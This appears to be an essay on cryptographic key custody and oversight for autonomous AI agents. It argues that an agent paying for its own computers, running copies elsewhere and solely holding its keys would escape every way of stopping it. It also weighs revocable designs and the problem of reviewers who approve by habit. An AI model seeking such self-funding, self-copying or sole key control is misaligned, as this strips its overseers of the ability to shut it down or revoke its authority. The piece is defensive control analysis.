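A company can stop most agents by no longer paying for their computers. That fails if the agent pays, and shutting down one copy fails if others are running elsewhere. If the agent also has sole custody of its keys, the company has no credential to revoke and loses all three ways of stopping it. Simple forms of this combination already exist. Suzuki describes a program on the Ethereum blockchain, by Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami, that pays for copies of itself by selling digital collectibles. The program depends on human buyers, whose purchases decide which copies succeed, but a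 capable agent could find other customers.

### Getting the benefits without sole custody

An agent can get most of the benefits of sole custody without being the only holder of its keys. A lasting identity needs a name that stays the same, but the keys behind that name can change. The DNS root has used three keys since 2010 and is still recognisably the same root. A company could likewise keep an agent's name and history in a register while replacing the agent's keys, and several companies could run the register jointly so that the name outlasts any one of them.

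The agent can also hold a signing key in a hardware device that prevents its operator from copying the key, while an outside issuer decides what the key may be used for. A supplier could then show that a disputed order was signed with that key. The operator could still certify another key under the same name, but a public log of issued certificates would expose this.

Doing without an issuer is harder. Budzyn and colleagues at the telecoms company Orange propose a shared ledger that distributes agents' public keys and records revocations. Separate issuers still vouch for what each agent is, and the researchers say explicitly that the ledger is not the root of trust. A monitoring system can trigger the rotation or revocation of an agent's keys. The ledger replaces the single database, but someone must still decide whose statements to believe.

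The disagreement is about who can make verifiers stop accepting a key. A bank can refuse a key that only the agent holds, so sole custody does not give the agent full control when the verifier can choose which keys to accept. On a public blockchain, the verifier is a program that accepts any valid signature. Sole custody there may be acceptable for a 416-weight network with play money. For an agent that can rewrite itself and spend real money, I think losing the ability to revoke the key outweighs the benefits.

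### What operators can do with the keys

Keeping keys outside the agent gives power to the people who hold them. An operator could forge an order in the agent's name and blame the AI, widen the agent's permissions to hide a payment, or cut off an agent that had recorded something embarrassing. Preventing the agent from controlling its own authority doesn't stop any of these abuses. Qin and colleagues list operator governance as an open problem.

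One answer is to choose root holders with different interests. The purchasing company could give one key each to its finance department, its security team, its auditor, its bank and a law firm. No two holders could change the root alone, and the company's own staff would hold only two of the five keys. Public records, such as the hash in Qin and colleagues' scheme, also help, as does outside inspection. IANA (2026) reports that the DNS root key has passed its sixteenth audit in a row without exceptions.

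These measures protect the root better than they protect daily operations. An administrator who runs the issuing service can misuse it every day without touching the root, and an annual audit may come too late. Requiring two people to approve changes to the issuer's rules would help, as would letting suppliers and the bank verify exported records with their own software. A small company may not have enough independent people to do this. If so, it would do better to pay an outside issuer than to give five keys to one manager's team.

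### Signing by habit

Operators may also approve everything without reading it. Reid and colleagues warn that oversight can saturate faster than people can intervene. If 10,000 agents each produce three new versions a week and each approval takes two minutes, the company needs 1,000 hours of review a week, or 25 full-time reviewers. With that workload, they would probably start approving requests unread, although I know of no good measurements of how quickly this happens with requests from AI agents.

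Adding signers helps less than it seems to. Suppose each signer has an even chance of spotting a harmful change. If three named people must all approve the change and each reads it independently, it passes 12.5% of the time. If the second and third sign because the first one did, it passes 50% of the time. If any three of five people can approve it, it also passes 50% of the time, even when all five read it carefully, because it can pass despite two refusals. Letting a single refusal stop the process until the holders have discussed it would reduce this to about 3%, but one stubborn holder could then cause delays.

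Keeping an approver is useful even if they sign out of habit. A defender of self-managed keys could correctly argue that each habitual signature is no better than letting the agent decide, but a careless approver can become careful again after an incident and still has the power to revoke. Nobody else has that power when the agent has sole custody of its keys.

The better remedy is to ask people for fewer signatures. Software can approve changes that stay within existing limits, and people can decide on new permissions, new issuers and new roots. IANA's root holders meet about four times a year, which leaves them time to read what they sign. The company can also occasionally add harmful test requests to the queue and count how often reviewers refuse them. If reviewers approve most of the test requests, the company should lower the agents' limits until it has fixed the review process.
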